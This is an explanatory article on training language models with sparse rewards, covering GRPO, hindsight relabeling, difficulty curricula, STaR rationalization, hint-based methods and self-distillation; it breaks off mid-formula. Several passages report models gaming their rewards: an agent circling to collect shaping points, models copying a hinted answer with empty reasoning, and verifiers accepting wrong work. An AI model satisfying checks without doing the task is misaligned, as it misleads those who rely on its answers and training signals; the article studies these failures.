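# Hindsight relabeling and difficulty curricula in reinforcement learning of language models

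## Why sparse rewards stall training, and two ways around them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on language models already trained on large amounts of text, to improve their mathematics, their programming and their ability to act as agents with tools. But if the model fails every attempt at a task, every attempt gets the same score, so training stalls on the tasks it cannot yet do.

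Hindsight relabeling and difficulty curricula are two kinds of technique for training despite sparse rewards. Relabeling changes the goal of a failed attempt so that the attempt counts as a success at something else. A curriculum keeps the goals unchanged and picks tasks that the model solves some of the time. Both are appealing largely because the designer doesn't have to write rewards for partial progress by hand.

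### From a prompt to an update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common form of this training. At each step, the training program draws a prompt, such as a competition problem, and the model samples several answers. An automatic check, called a verifier, scores each answer. It may compare the final result with a stored one, run a test suite, or call a judge, a language model that decides whether an attempt satisfies its goal. The program then uses these scores to adjust the model's weights. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the prompt, the model's text or actions, and whatever the environment returned.

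In the simplest case, the reward is 1 when the verifier accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards of this kind and samples 16 answers to each of 16 prompts at every step. A prompt's pass rate is the fraction of the current model's attempts that the verifier accepts. This includes false accepts, where the verifier accepts work that does not do the intended task.

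*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular way of turning such scores into an update, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and measures the answers to one prompt against each other. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage:

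advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator 0 for each answer. The standard deviation is also 0, so working code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from any of the answers, whether they went wrong in the last line or were nonsense throughout.

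Eight successes have the same effect. Bae and colleagues state more generally that a prompt's rewards provide no gradient when its pass rate is 0 or 1. GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defines it also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, so on such a prompt only that penalty changes the weights. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe that begins with mathematics, omits the penalty and uses only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This removes groups with no reward gradient from the update, but it doesn't help the model learn from hard prompts. At a pass rate of 1%, all eight answers in a group will be wrong about 92% of the time.

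### Paying for progress

A sparse reward is given only when the whole task succeeds, so it reflects the task's actual goal. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that reward functions that exactly match a task's true measure of performance are often sparse. They also observe that experts tend to replace these rewards with denser ones by trial and error, because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. The usual replacement is a shaped reward, which the designer creates by hand to reward partial progress and either adds to the sparse reward or uses instead of it.

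Designers distrust shaped rewards because an agent can collect points for progress without finishing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and gave no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from the paper that Klassen quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned points on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

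*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) fixes this by assigning every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that can represent how promising the state is. It then adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, a loop back to the start yields no total bonus, because the gains and losses in potential cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other form may change it unless one assumes more about the task. But the designer has to supply the potential. Klassen suggests approximating the value of each state under the best policy, for which distance to the exit works well in a grid world. An unfinished proof or a half-repaired program has no such ready distance, and a designer who could estimate its value well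 would already have much of what training is supposed to find.

### Storing a failure under the goal it reached

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) keeps the sparse reward and changes the goal. It uses the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, although the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

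The method, HER for short, needs an agent that takes both the current state and a goal as input, and a replay buffer, which stores past moves so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly. After each episode, the program stores every move with the original goal and its reward, then stores the moves again with a goal that the episode did reach and recomputed rewards. The second record is as accurate as the first because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. This is the original form of hindsight relabeling. The substituted goal is called the hindsight goal, and the rule, program or model that writes it is called the relabeler.

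Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce the idea with a toy task. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting string into a random target. It gets −1 for every step that does not land on the target and 0 for one that does. Take four bits, a start of 0000 and a target of 0110, and let an untrained agent flip bits more or less at random:

| Action | New state | Reward, goal 0110 | Reward, hindsight goal 1001 |
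|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 3 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 1 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 4 | 1011 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

Every move in the episode earns −1 under the original goal. With the hindsight goal of 1001, the last move succeeds, and the network can learn from it to flip bit 3 in state 1011. From enough such examples, it can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the goal. Because the network receives both the current state and the goal as input, it can apply this rule to goals it has never reached.

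With four bits there are only 16 possible strings, so an agent could succeed by chance. With 40 bits there are about a trillion, and Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that methods for encouraging exploration do not help because there are too many strings to search. In their experiment, a standard algorithm (DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning) solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. They concede that a shaped reward based on the distance between the strings would also have solved it.

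The harder test was a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The base algorithm solved none of these tasks on its own but solved all three almost perfectly with relabeling. Shaped rewards based on the object's distance from the target failed on every task, with or without relabeling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this was because the shaped reward differed considerably from the actual condition for success and because it punished clumsy early moves, so that in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. Relabeling helped even when every episode had the same target, which suggests that practice at other goals carries over to the intended one.

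The amount of relabeling matters, though. The best results came from four or eight extra goals per move, drawn from states the agent reached later in the same episode. Beyond eight, performance fell because ordinary experience became a small part of the memory. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found much the same when they added HER to AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns from its own search. The agent struggled with the sparse reward when too few samples were relabeled and became less stable when there were too many.

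Relabeling cannot simply be added to the algorithms that now train language models. HER assumes an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from behaviour the current policy did not produce. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and it is designed to learn from answers that a very recent copy of the model sampled for the same prompt. If relabeling changes the prompt, the answer is no longer a sample of what the model would do when given that prompt. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapted relabeling to policy-gradient methods and reported stable learning at 16 bits, but the same method made no progress at 50 bits in a comparison in *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

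### When the goal is a sentence

Relabeling was easy in these tasks because the goals were states or simple parts of states, so the relabeler only had to copy the final string of bits or the final position of the box. A program could also test success by checking whether two strings were equal or a distance was below some tolerance, so a hindsight goal could not be wrong.

When goals are written in language, someone must describe in words what the agent did, and someone must judge whether the description is true. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* that no known function turns a state into an instruction, and that several instructions fit the same state. For example, an agent that lifts a banana has also lifted something yellow.

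An early approach used a program with privileged information to write the new instruction. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) trained agents in a 3D environment with instructions such as "Go to the armor". If the agent reached the blue torch instead, a "teacher" that read the simulator's internal state supplied the instruction to go to the blue torch. This access made the labels correct, but few real tasks have such a teacher.

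*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained the relabeler on the agent's own successes. The agent moved around a small grid and had to fetch one of ten objects, following an instruction that named the object's size, shade, colour and type. Whenever the agent succeeded, the program saved the final state with the instruction. The two had to match because the environment had just rewarded the agent. A second network learned from these pairs to generate an instruction from a final state. After 1,000 successes, that network began to relabel failed episodes, and the program stored them as successes.

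At that point the relabeler got fewer than one instruction in five entirely right, yet the agent began to improve immediately. As the agent succeeded more often, it produced more training pairs for the relabeler, whose accuracy climbed to 78%. By the end the agent did nearly as well as one with a perfect relabeler, while an agent without relabeling stayed near 10% success. Shaping also got learning going quickly, using a bonus of 0.25 for each attribute that the fetched object shared with the instruction. Shaping needs this sort of knowledge about the task, and here the designers knew which four attributes mattered.

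Cideron and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the output of a perfect relabeler. With each attribute wrong half the time, only about one instruction in sixteen would be entirely correct, yet the agent still performed 80% as well as with clean labels. This may be partly because fewer than two attributes, on average, are enough to identify an object in their grid world, so a half-wrong instruction often still points to the right object. Sumers and colleagues found a larger drop in performance in a simulated house. They had a pretrained model describe which of ten objects an agent had lifted, and only 54.7% of its descriptions contained the object's usual name. After imitating the relabeled episodes, the agent lifted the requested object 64.4% of the time, compared with 97.9% with true labels.

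HIGhER also loses HER's ability to work when the agent has never succeeded. HER's relabeler needs no training, but HIGhER needs successes before it can describe failures, so an agent with a pass rate of zero stays at zero. Language models can describe an attempt without this training, but they lack the environment's guarantee that the description is true. A related technique, rationalization, shows the model the correct answer and trains it on the reasoning it then produces.

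### Choosing the task instead

The other way around sparse rewards is a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the training tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues call HER an implicit curriculum, because an unskilled agent reaches only easy goals and the hindsight goals get harder as it improves. An explicit curriculum selects the tasks themselves. Bae and colleagues trace the idea to the "zone of proximal development" in education research, the range where tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for the learner. Some curricula sort the problems before training begins. Others measure pass rates as the model changes and, in online difficulty filtering, keep only the prompts in a middle band. Both methods leave the original goals unchanged, but the model can't learn from a prompt on which every attempt fails until practice on other prompts brings it within reach.

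Neither technique requires anyone to decide how much reward partial progress should earn, but both still depend on a judgment of what the model did. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the formula that served as their proxy for reaching the goal, so when they saw the bicycle going in circles, they could tell which term to blame. With relabeling, the reward depends on a description of what happened and on a judge's ruling that the description is true. With a curriculum, the choice of what to practise depends on a pass rate, which counts every answer the verifier accepts, including any wrong ones. This leaves open where the proxy lies when nobody shapes the reward by hand, and whether a model trained against it learns the task or learns to satisfy the check.

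## Reasoning generated with the answer in view

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, it can still learn from the correct answer, which the dataset usually contains. In a method called rationalization, the model writes reasoning with the answer in view, then trains on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed this to get a self-training loop improving again after it had stopped.

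Like hindsight relabeling, rationalization changes the prompt attached to a finished attempt. HER's relabeled records are as accurate as the originals, but a rationalized record pairs a question with reasoning that the model generated with the answer in its prompt and might never generate from the question alone.

### The STaR loop

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", needs a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked reasoning, and a handful of worked examples (ten, for instance) to put in the prompt. Each round has five steps:

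1. The current model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again.
4. The program keeps this new reasoning if it ends in the right answer, and deletes the hint from the prompt.
5. The program fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything it kept, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

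In a multiple-choice question, the hint is a mark beside the correct option. In one of the worked examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The reasoning starts from the idea that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and concludes that it is the cart.

Steps 3 and 4 are the rationalization. Without them, the loop can train only on questions the model already answers correctly, so progress ends when the model solves no new questions in a round. Step 5 restarts from the original model each time because repeatedly training the same model risks overfitting. Gains therefore carry over only through the training data, which improves from round to round.

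No step in the loop checks the reasoning itself. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning that leads to the right answer is generally better than reasoning that does not.

### The weight that STaR leaves out

Steps 1 and 2 amount to a simple form of reinforcement learning. Take a question x with stored answer y, and let the model sample reasoning r and an answer ŷ. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient for that question is:

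gradient = average, over samples (r, ŷ) from p(· | x), of 1[ŷ = y] × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)

The term 1[ŷ = y] is the reward, and ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) is the change in the weights that makes this sample more likely. A wrong answer has zero reward, so its sample is in effect discarded. Fine-tuning on the reasoning that survives step 2 therefore approximates a policy-gradient update with a sparse reward. Zelikman and colleagues point out two shortcuts in the approximation. The model takes its most likely token at each step instead of sampling at random, and the program takes several gradient steps on the same batch.

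The formula assumes that the samples come from p(· | x), the model with only the question in view. Rationalized reasoning comes from p(· | x, hint). Zelikman and colleagues say that one could frame this as an off-policy estimate of the same objective. The usual correction in such an estimate is an importance weight, which multiplies each sample by how likely it is under the intended distribution relative to the one that produced it:

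weight = p(r, y | x) ÷ p(r, y | x, hint)

STaR has no such weight. Every rationale that passes the filter counts once, however unlikely it is without the answer. Suppose the hinted model is equally likely to write two arguments for the same answer. The first is a derivation that the model sometimes finds unaided, and the second works backwards from the answer in a way that makes sense only to someone who knows it:

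| Argument | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Importance weight | Weight in STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Backwards argument | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.000005 | 1 |

A correct weighting would favour the derivation by 10,000 to 1, and STaR trains on both equally.

But rationalization can teach the model about hard problems only because the weight is left out. With the weight restored, a question the model almost never solves would barely affect training, because every route to the answer is improbable and so every weight is close to zero. Leaving the weight out assumes that text the model would hardly ever write by itself is still worth imitating, and how well that assumption holds depends on the task.

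### What rationalization did for GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The results are now of historical interest. GPT-J solved 3.1% of the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K, a standard test set, when its prompt included worked examples. The other test in the table, CommonsenseQA, has everyday questions with five answer options each.

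| Test | Trained to answer directly | STaR without rationalization | STaR with rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement over direct answering came from the loop without rationalization. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization added 3.7 points and brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The final training set contained rationalized reasoning for only 8.5% of the questions. The model solved another 78.2% without a hint, compared with 69.7% in the run without rationalization, so some of the benefit was probably indirect.

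Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K. It supplied reasoning for about 37 training questions (0.5%), because GPT-J seldom wrote a solution that ended in the correct answer even when shown that answer. The score was 0.6 points higher with rationalization, a gain of about eight test questions, but ten additional rounds of training may account for it.

Rationalization helped most clearly with adding long numbers, where the model writes out the sum digit by digit, with carries, before giving the total. One round with rationalization raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. The model could also learn several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it did badly on sums of one length until it had mastered the length below. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples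 without written working.

Addition suits the method because a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total, so checking the total also checks the working. Zelikman and colleagues note that this check is less reliable when the model can see the answer, since it can make a mistake and still copy the right total. In CommonsenseQA, the final answer is much weaker evidence about the reasoning before it.

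### Right answers with empty arguments

Suppose a model solves 40% of the questions in a set and guesses at random on the other 60%. With five options per question, a fifth of the guesses are right, which is 12% of all questions. The filter keeps the 52% of questions answered correctly, and about 23% of the reasoning it keeps (12 ÷ 52) is unsound. With two options, half the guesses are right, so the filter keeps 70% of the questions and about 43% of the kept reasoning is unsound. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the unsound share falls to about 0.15%.

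Once the model can see the answer, having more options no longer helps to keep out unsound reasoning, because a model that cannot solve the problem can still copy the hint. In the five-option example, 48% of the questions go on to step 3. If the model copied the hint on all of them without a sound argument, the unsound share of the training data would rise from 23% before rationalization to 60%. That is a worst case, since a hint can also help a model find a good argument. Zelikman and colleagues accept that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter them.

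They also collected examples from CommonsenseQA in which the model chose the right answer but gave no real reason for it. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, so it chose "increased knowledge". Asked about the tree a small dog might bark up after a squirrel ran home, it argued only that squirrels are not small dogs. In another example, it restated the question and then stated its choice.

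One failure came directly from the hints. In some runs, the program left hints in a few training examples so that the model would not lose the ability to rationalize. The model apparently learned that the final answer always matched the hint. Asked where a man had been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it generated reasoning that people wait for flights at airports, then gave the stored answer, "train station".

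In a small test, twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations of correctly answered questions. They were 30% more likely to rank a STaR-trained model's explanation above one from GPT-J before training. The STaR-trained model was trained without rationalization, so the test does not show whether the hints damaged the reasoning.

An alternative to showing a model the right answer is to sample more answers at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, so that a model that usually fails may occasionally succeed. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 in place of rationalization, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with the plain loop. More random sampling produced more right answers from wrong reasoning. In the addition task, the written working became nonsense and learning stalled.

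*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, a method that samples many solutions to each problem at random, keeps those that pass a binary check, fine-tunes the base model on them and repeats the process a few times. Singh and colleagues tried rationalization, in which the model is given the answer and generates reasoning for it, in preliminary experiments. They left it out because it substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but incorrect reasoning. With PaLM 2 models, ReST-EM did considerably better on competition mathematics and programming problems than fine-tuning on human-written solutions alone.

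The two teams disagree about random sampling, but both worry about unsound reasoning that passes the filter. They probably disagree because they used different models and tasks. When a stronger model samples an unusual solution to a competition problem, the reasoning has a fair chance of being sound, and the model is unlikely to reach the right answer by luck. GPT-J was a weaker model, and on five-way multiple choice a random guess is right one time in five. Random sampling is now standard in RLVR, but it still fails on problems that the model has almost no chance of solving correctly.

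### Putting the weight back

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, start from a different objective and arrive at a better weighting. They treat the reasoning, which they write as z, as a hidden variable between question and answer. The quantity to increase is the logarithm of the model's total probability of reaching the right answer by any route. Its gradient is:

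∇ log p(y | x) = average, over reasoning z from p(z | x, y), of ∇ log p(z | x)

The posterior, p(z | x, y), is what remains of the distribution over reasoning the model might write from the question alone after removing all reasoning that ends in a wrong answer and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the derivation and the backwards argument in the table above were the only two routes to the answer, the derivation would get 99.99% of the probability.

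The rescaling also keeps hard questions from losing their influence on training. The policy gradient for a question equals this gradient multiplied by the model's pass rate, so a pass rate of 1% cuts the question's influence to a hundredth. Taking the logarithm divides out the pass rate, so a hard question counts as much as an easy one. The different arguments for its answer are still weighted relative to one another by how likely they are without the hint.

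Sampling from the posterior directly isn't feasible, so the method, called TRICE, approximates it with a memory that holds one rationale per question:

1. At the start, the model fills the memory with rationales, and may see the right answer while it does so.
2. For each question in a training batch, the current model writes a new rationale without seeing the answer.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, it replaces the one in memory. If it doesn't, the old one stays.
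4. The program trains the model on the rationales in memory that reach the right answer.

TRICE uses hinted rationales as a fallback. Once the model solves a question unaided, its own reasoning replaces the hinted rationale. A refined version also trains the model to make incorrect new rationales less likely, and these rationales influence training more as the model becomes more accurate. Phan and colleagues report that TRICE typically improved accuracy more than STaR did on GSM8K and on the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. It also outperformed fine-tuning on human-written reasoning.

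They describe STaR as a biased version of the same procedure that underweights difficult examples when rationalization fails. The GSM8K run fits this description, since hardly any of the unsolved problems entered the training data.

TRICE still has trouble when the pass rate is very low. The average wait before a new rationale replaces the old one is 1 divided by the pass rate, so at a pass rate of 1% it takes 100 attempts. If the model never solves a problem, the hinted rationale stays in memory and the model keeps training on it at full weight, as in STaR. The correction also doesn't filter out lucky guesses, because the posterior includes every argument that ends in the right answer, and on a yes-or-no question a bad argument may be quite likely even without a hint.

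### Leaving the hint in the prompt

RLVR systems often discard prompts with a pass rate of zero. Several newer methods keep some of these prompts and make them easier by adding a hint or the beginning of a solution. Usually, the model sees the hint when it writes its answer, and the hint is still in the prompt when the program computes the update. The answer is then a true sample of what the model does with that prompt, so the update needs no importance weight to correct for the hint. But the model learns to solve the problem with help that it won't have later.

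The precursor is *reverse curriculum* learning, in which a learner starts near the end of a solution, then moves to earlier and earlier starting points. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this to language models under the name R3. The prompt contains the first steps of a human solution, and the model finishes it. If a solution has five steps and the model starts after the fourth, its success depends only on the last step. Moving the start back one step tests the fourth and fifth together. A reward for the final answer can therefore give some of the benefit of a reward for each step, without anyone grading the steps.

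In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) start the model from only two points in a worked solution. They took 220,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and kept the 26,000 that a small model solved at most once in eight attempts. They added the first half of the solution, measured in tokens, to each problem as a hint, then kept the hinted problems that the model being trained solved at most four times in eight. After 100 steps of GRPO on these, they cut the hint to the first quarter of the solution and trained for another 1,900 steps. A third stage without hints brought no further gain.

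A hint containing half the solution can leave the model little to work out. In one example, the problem describes a function f on the positive whole numbers, and the model must find all possible values of f(1000). The hint reveals that applying the function twice returns the original number, that odd numbers stay fixed, and that each even number either stays fixed or swaps with another even number. Before training, the model solved 6,391 of the 26,000 problems in all eight attempts without a hint, 7,159 with a quarter of the solution and 17,741 with half. The number it never solved fell from 3,812 without a hint to 3,155 with a quarter of the solution and 143 with half.

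Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the speed-up. Suppose a correct solution has two halves and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of writing each. It will find the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts, but with the first half supplied as a hint, it needs only about 100. The argument depends on the model having a reasonable chance of writing the hint itself. If that chance is negligible, the model may learn to finish the solution from the hint and still fail without it.

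The baseline was Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already trained extensively in mathematics. QuestA raised its average over five competition-level benchmarks from 53.14% to 63.26%, with no hints in the test. Most of this gain came from practice on harder problems. When Li and colleagues trained the model on the same problems for the same number of steps without hints, it reached 60.44%, so the hints account for only the last 2.82 points. The hints also made training faster, and the model passed the no-hint result after 1,100 steps instead of 2,000. Many of the problems were within the model's reach from the start, so QuestA is a mild test of whether a model can learn to solve problems that start out of reach.

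*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, a method that prepares hints by rationalization. The model sees the question and the right answer, explains why the answer is right, and then reduces the explanation to a general hint about the knowledge needed. Training uses ordinary GRPO until progress stops. After that, NuRL adds the hint only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. It then samples eight more attempts, seven with the hint and one without.

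In tests without hints, NuRL improved on GRPO by 1.62, 1.75 and 0.79 points for three small models, averaged over six benchmarks. Training with hints from a stronger model raised the first gain to 3.44 points. The gains are modest, although the GRPO baseline had 16 attempts at every question, while NuRL used 16 only when its earlier attempts had all failed.

Of the kinds of hint compared, abstract clues worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then a full explanation of the answer, and last the answer itself. Although the prompt containing the answer included instructions not to accept it blindly and to reason independently, the model often learned to output the answer without real reasoning, because that was enough to earn the reward. Its accuracy then dropped sharply when the answer was no longer provided. GPT-J used the same shortcut on the question about the wife from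 France. When clues were given on every problem instead of only after failures, one model's accuracy on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, fell to about 53%, below the 56.92% of GRPO without clues.

Chen and colleagues also claim that NuRL extends the range of questions a model can solve, because it raises the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, that share rose from 63.6% with GRPO to 69.7% with NuRL using the model's own clues. But GPQA offers four options per question, so random guessing would answer practically every question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. The increase may only mean that the model's guesses became more varied. Its single-attempt accuracy rose only from 27.98% to 28.28%, and guessing alone would give 25%.

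Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *POPE*, using problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all of 128 long attempts. For each problem, they gave the model openings of a human-written solution at evenly spaced lengths and chose the shortest one with which it succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instructed the model to study the partial solution and complete it. Half of the training prompts for these problems included the partial solution, and the other half were the same problems without it.

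The table gives results for prompts with no partial solution. The hard set has 256 problems, and HMMT 2025 is a difficult mathematics competition not used in training. The columns for 16 attempts show how often at least one attempt was right.

| Training | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 29.06% | 52.99% |
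| Ordinary RL on the hard set | 13.55% | 32.89% | 31.04% | 63.79% |
| POPE on the hard set | 15.50% | 42.53% | 37.81% | 67.49% |
| Ordinary RL, hard set and 1,000 easier problems | 2.24% | 25.12% | 37.03% | 60.07% |
| POPE, hard set and 1,000 easier problems | 13.98% | 36.42% | 40.45% | 70.38% |
| Imitation of the full human solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 24.50% | 48.09% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did surprisingly well on problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model may still solve such problems occasionally, and training can build on those rare successes. When training used only hard problems, POPE's partial solutions raised the score by about two points with one attempt per problem and by almost ten with 16. They helped far more when training also included easier problems. Ordinary training then improved mainly on problems the model could already solve, and its score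 on the hard set dropped to 2.24%, while POPE kept most of its gain.

The hard set was also the training set, so some of those gains could come from remembering particular problems. The HMMT scores are better evidence that the benefit carries over to other problems, and POPE leads there too. On AIME 2025, an easier competition, the partial solutions made almost no difference when training also included the easier problems (62.01% against 61.88%).

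In the last row, the model was trained to imitate the human solutions directly, and it scored below the base model even on HMMT. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human solutions and the model's reasoning. They also tried a method closer to STaR, training the model to imitate the partial solution followed by its own successful completion. This reached 5.14% on the hard set, better than imitating whole solutions but well below ordinary reinforcement learning.

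Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a partial solution still helps once the solution is gone because the model restates earlier steps, checks them and sometimes goes back, rather than only continuing from the last line of the hint. In doing so, it learns to succeed from points closer to the bare question, and later, without the hint, it only has to reach one of those points. They tested this by instructing the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention any part of the hint. This raised success with the hint but lowered success without it. The partial solutions and the reward rule were the same in both runs, so a training curve measured on hinted problems would have shown an improvement even as success without hints got worse.

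### A teacher that has read the solution

On-policy self-distillation uses the solution in another way. The model writes its answer without help, as it would in normal use. A second copy of the model, the teacher, has the solution in its prompt and goes through the same text token by token. At each position the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Zhao and colleagues (2026) and gives a loss of this form for each position:

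loss = sum, over possible next tokens a, of q(a) × [log q(a) − log p(a)]

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two are equal. In practice, the method caps how much any one token can add to the loss, so that a few large differences don't dominate it.

Self-distillation provides a training signal even when all eight attempts in a group fail, because the student gets a target at every token whether or not its answer was right. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons for the method's popularity. The other two are that it needs no outside model as the teacher and that the student learns on text it produces itself. The last point is an important difference from STaR, which trains on whole arguments written with the answer in view. In self-distillation, the student writes the text and the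 solution affects only the targets.

Those targets still come from a model that has been given the solution. Suppose the student has made a doubtful step and gives a 10% probability to "Wait" as the next word, which would start a check. The teacher may not need to check because it has the solution, so it might give "Wait" only 1%. Training then pushes the student towards 1%, although the student doesn't have the solution and does need to check.

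*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, reports that a teacher model that is shown the answer stops expressing uncertainty. According to the review, the same information harms models that reason at length before answering but helps instruction-tuned ones. Showing the teacher a full demonstration gives the best results when the student's length limit is short, but the effect reverses as the limit grows. Showing the teacher only the final answer barely changes the student's performance. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work that also attributes the harm to the loss of phrases that express uncertainty.

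One response is to change what the teacher sees. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) argues that a complete solution mixes mathematical relations that could be useful on other problems with a particular answer, order of steps and wording. It proposes giving the teacher a description of the problem's structure instead, while the student still sees only the question. Like NuRL's step from an explanation to an abstract clue, this aims to remove details that help only with the problem at hand.

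It is also uncertain how much the solution helps the teacher. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* tests whether the teacher can solve problems that the base model fails, repair the faulty beginning of a student's answer, and locate errors. Each test compares a teacher given the correct solution with one given only the problem and one given a shuffled reference. If the teacher does no better with the correct solution than with the shuffled one, its targets reflect the presence of extra text in the prompt, and the student learns nothing from the solution itself.

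## Rewriting the instruction to fit the output

Single-turn relabeling keeps the model's answer and changes the question to fit it, whereas hints and partial solutions help the model produce a better answer to the original question. For example, if a model writes a five-line poem when the prompt asked for four lines, the training program can store the poem with a prompt that asks for five.

A single reply is easier to relabel than the many actions of an agent, but the reply still has to satisfy the new prompt. For the poem, a program can check this by counting the lines. Other methods use a stored answer, a human rating, an interpreter that runs the model's code, or a judge. What the model learns depends on how accurate the check is and how much information it gives about the reply.

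### Asking for a wrong answer

Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) gives every failure the same new instruction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, presented it as, to their knowledge, the first use of hindsight relabeling on language models. They treat the instruction as the goal, the question and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Training alternates between two phases:

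1. **Online sampling.** The model receives questions with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and samples answers at a temperature of 1, which gives some variety.
2. **Offline relabeling.** A script compares each answer with the stored one. If they match, the instruction stays. If they don't, the script changes it to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on all the pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

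One question gives the date as Christmas Eve 1937 and asks for the date ten days earlier. The options are 14 December 2026, 14 December 2007 and 14 December 1937. If the model picks 2007, HIR trains it to pick 2007 when the instruction asks for a wrong answer. The output does follow the new instruction, but that instruction is much less specific than a hindsight goal in HER, which is the exact state the agent reached. Two of the three dates here satisfy it, and almost any text would if the question had no options.

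The loss has three terms:

loss = supervised + α × contrastive + β × entropy

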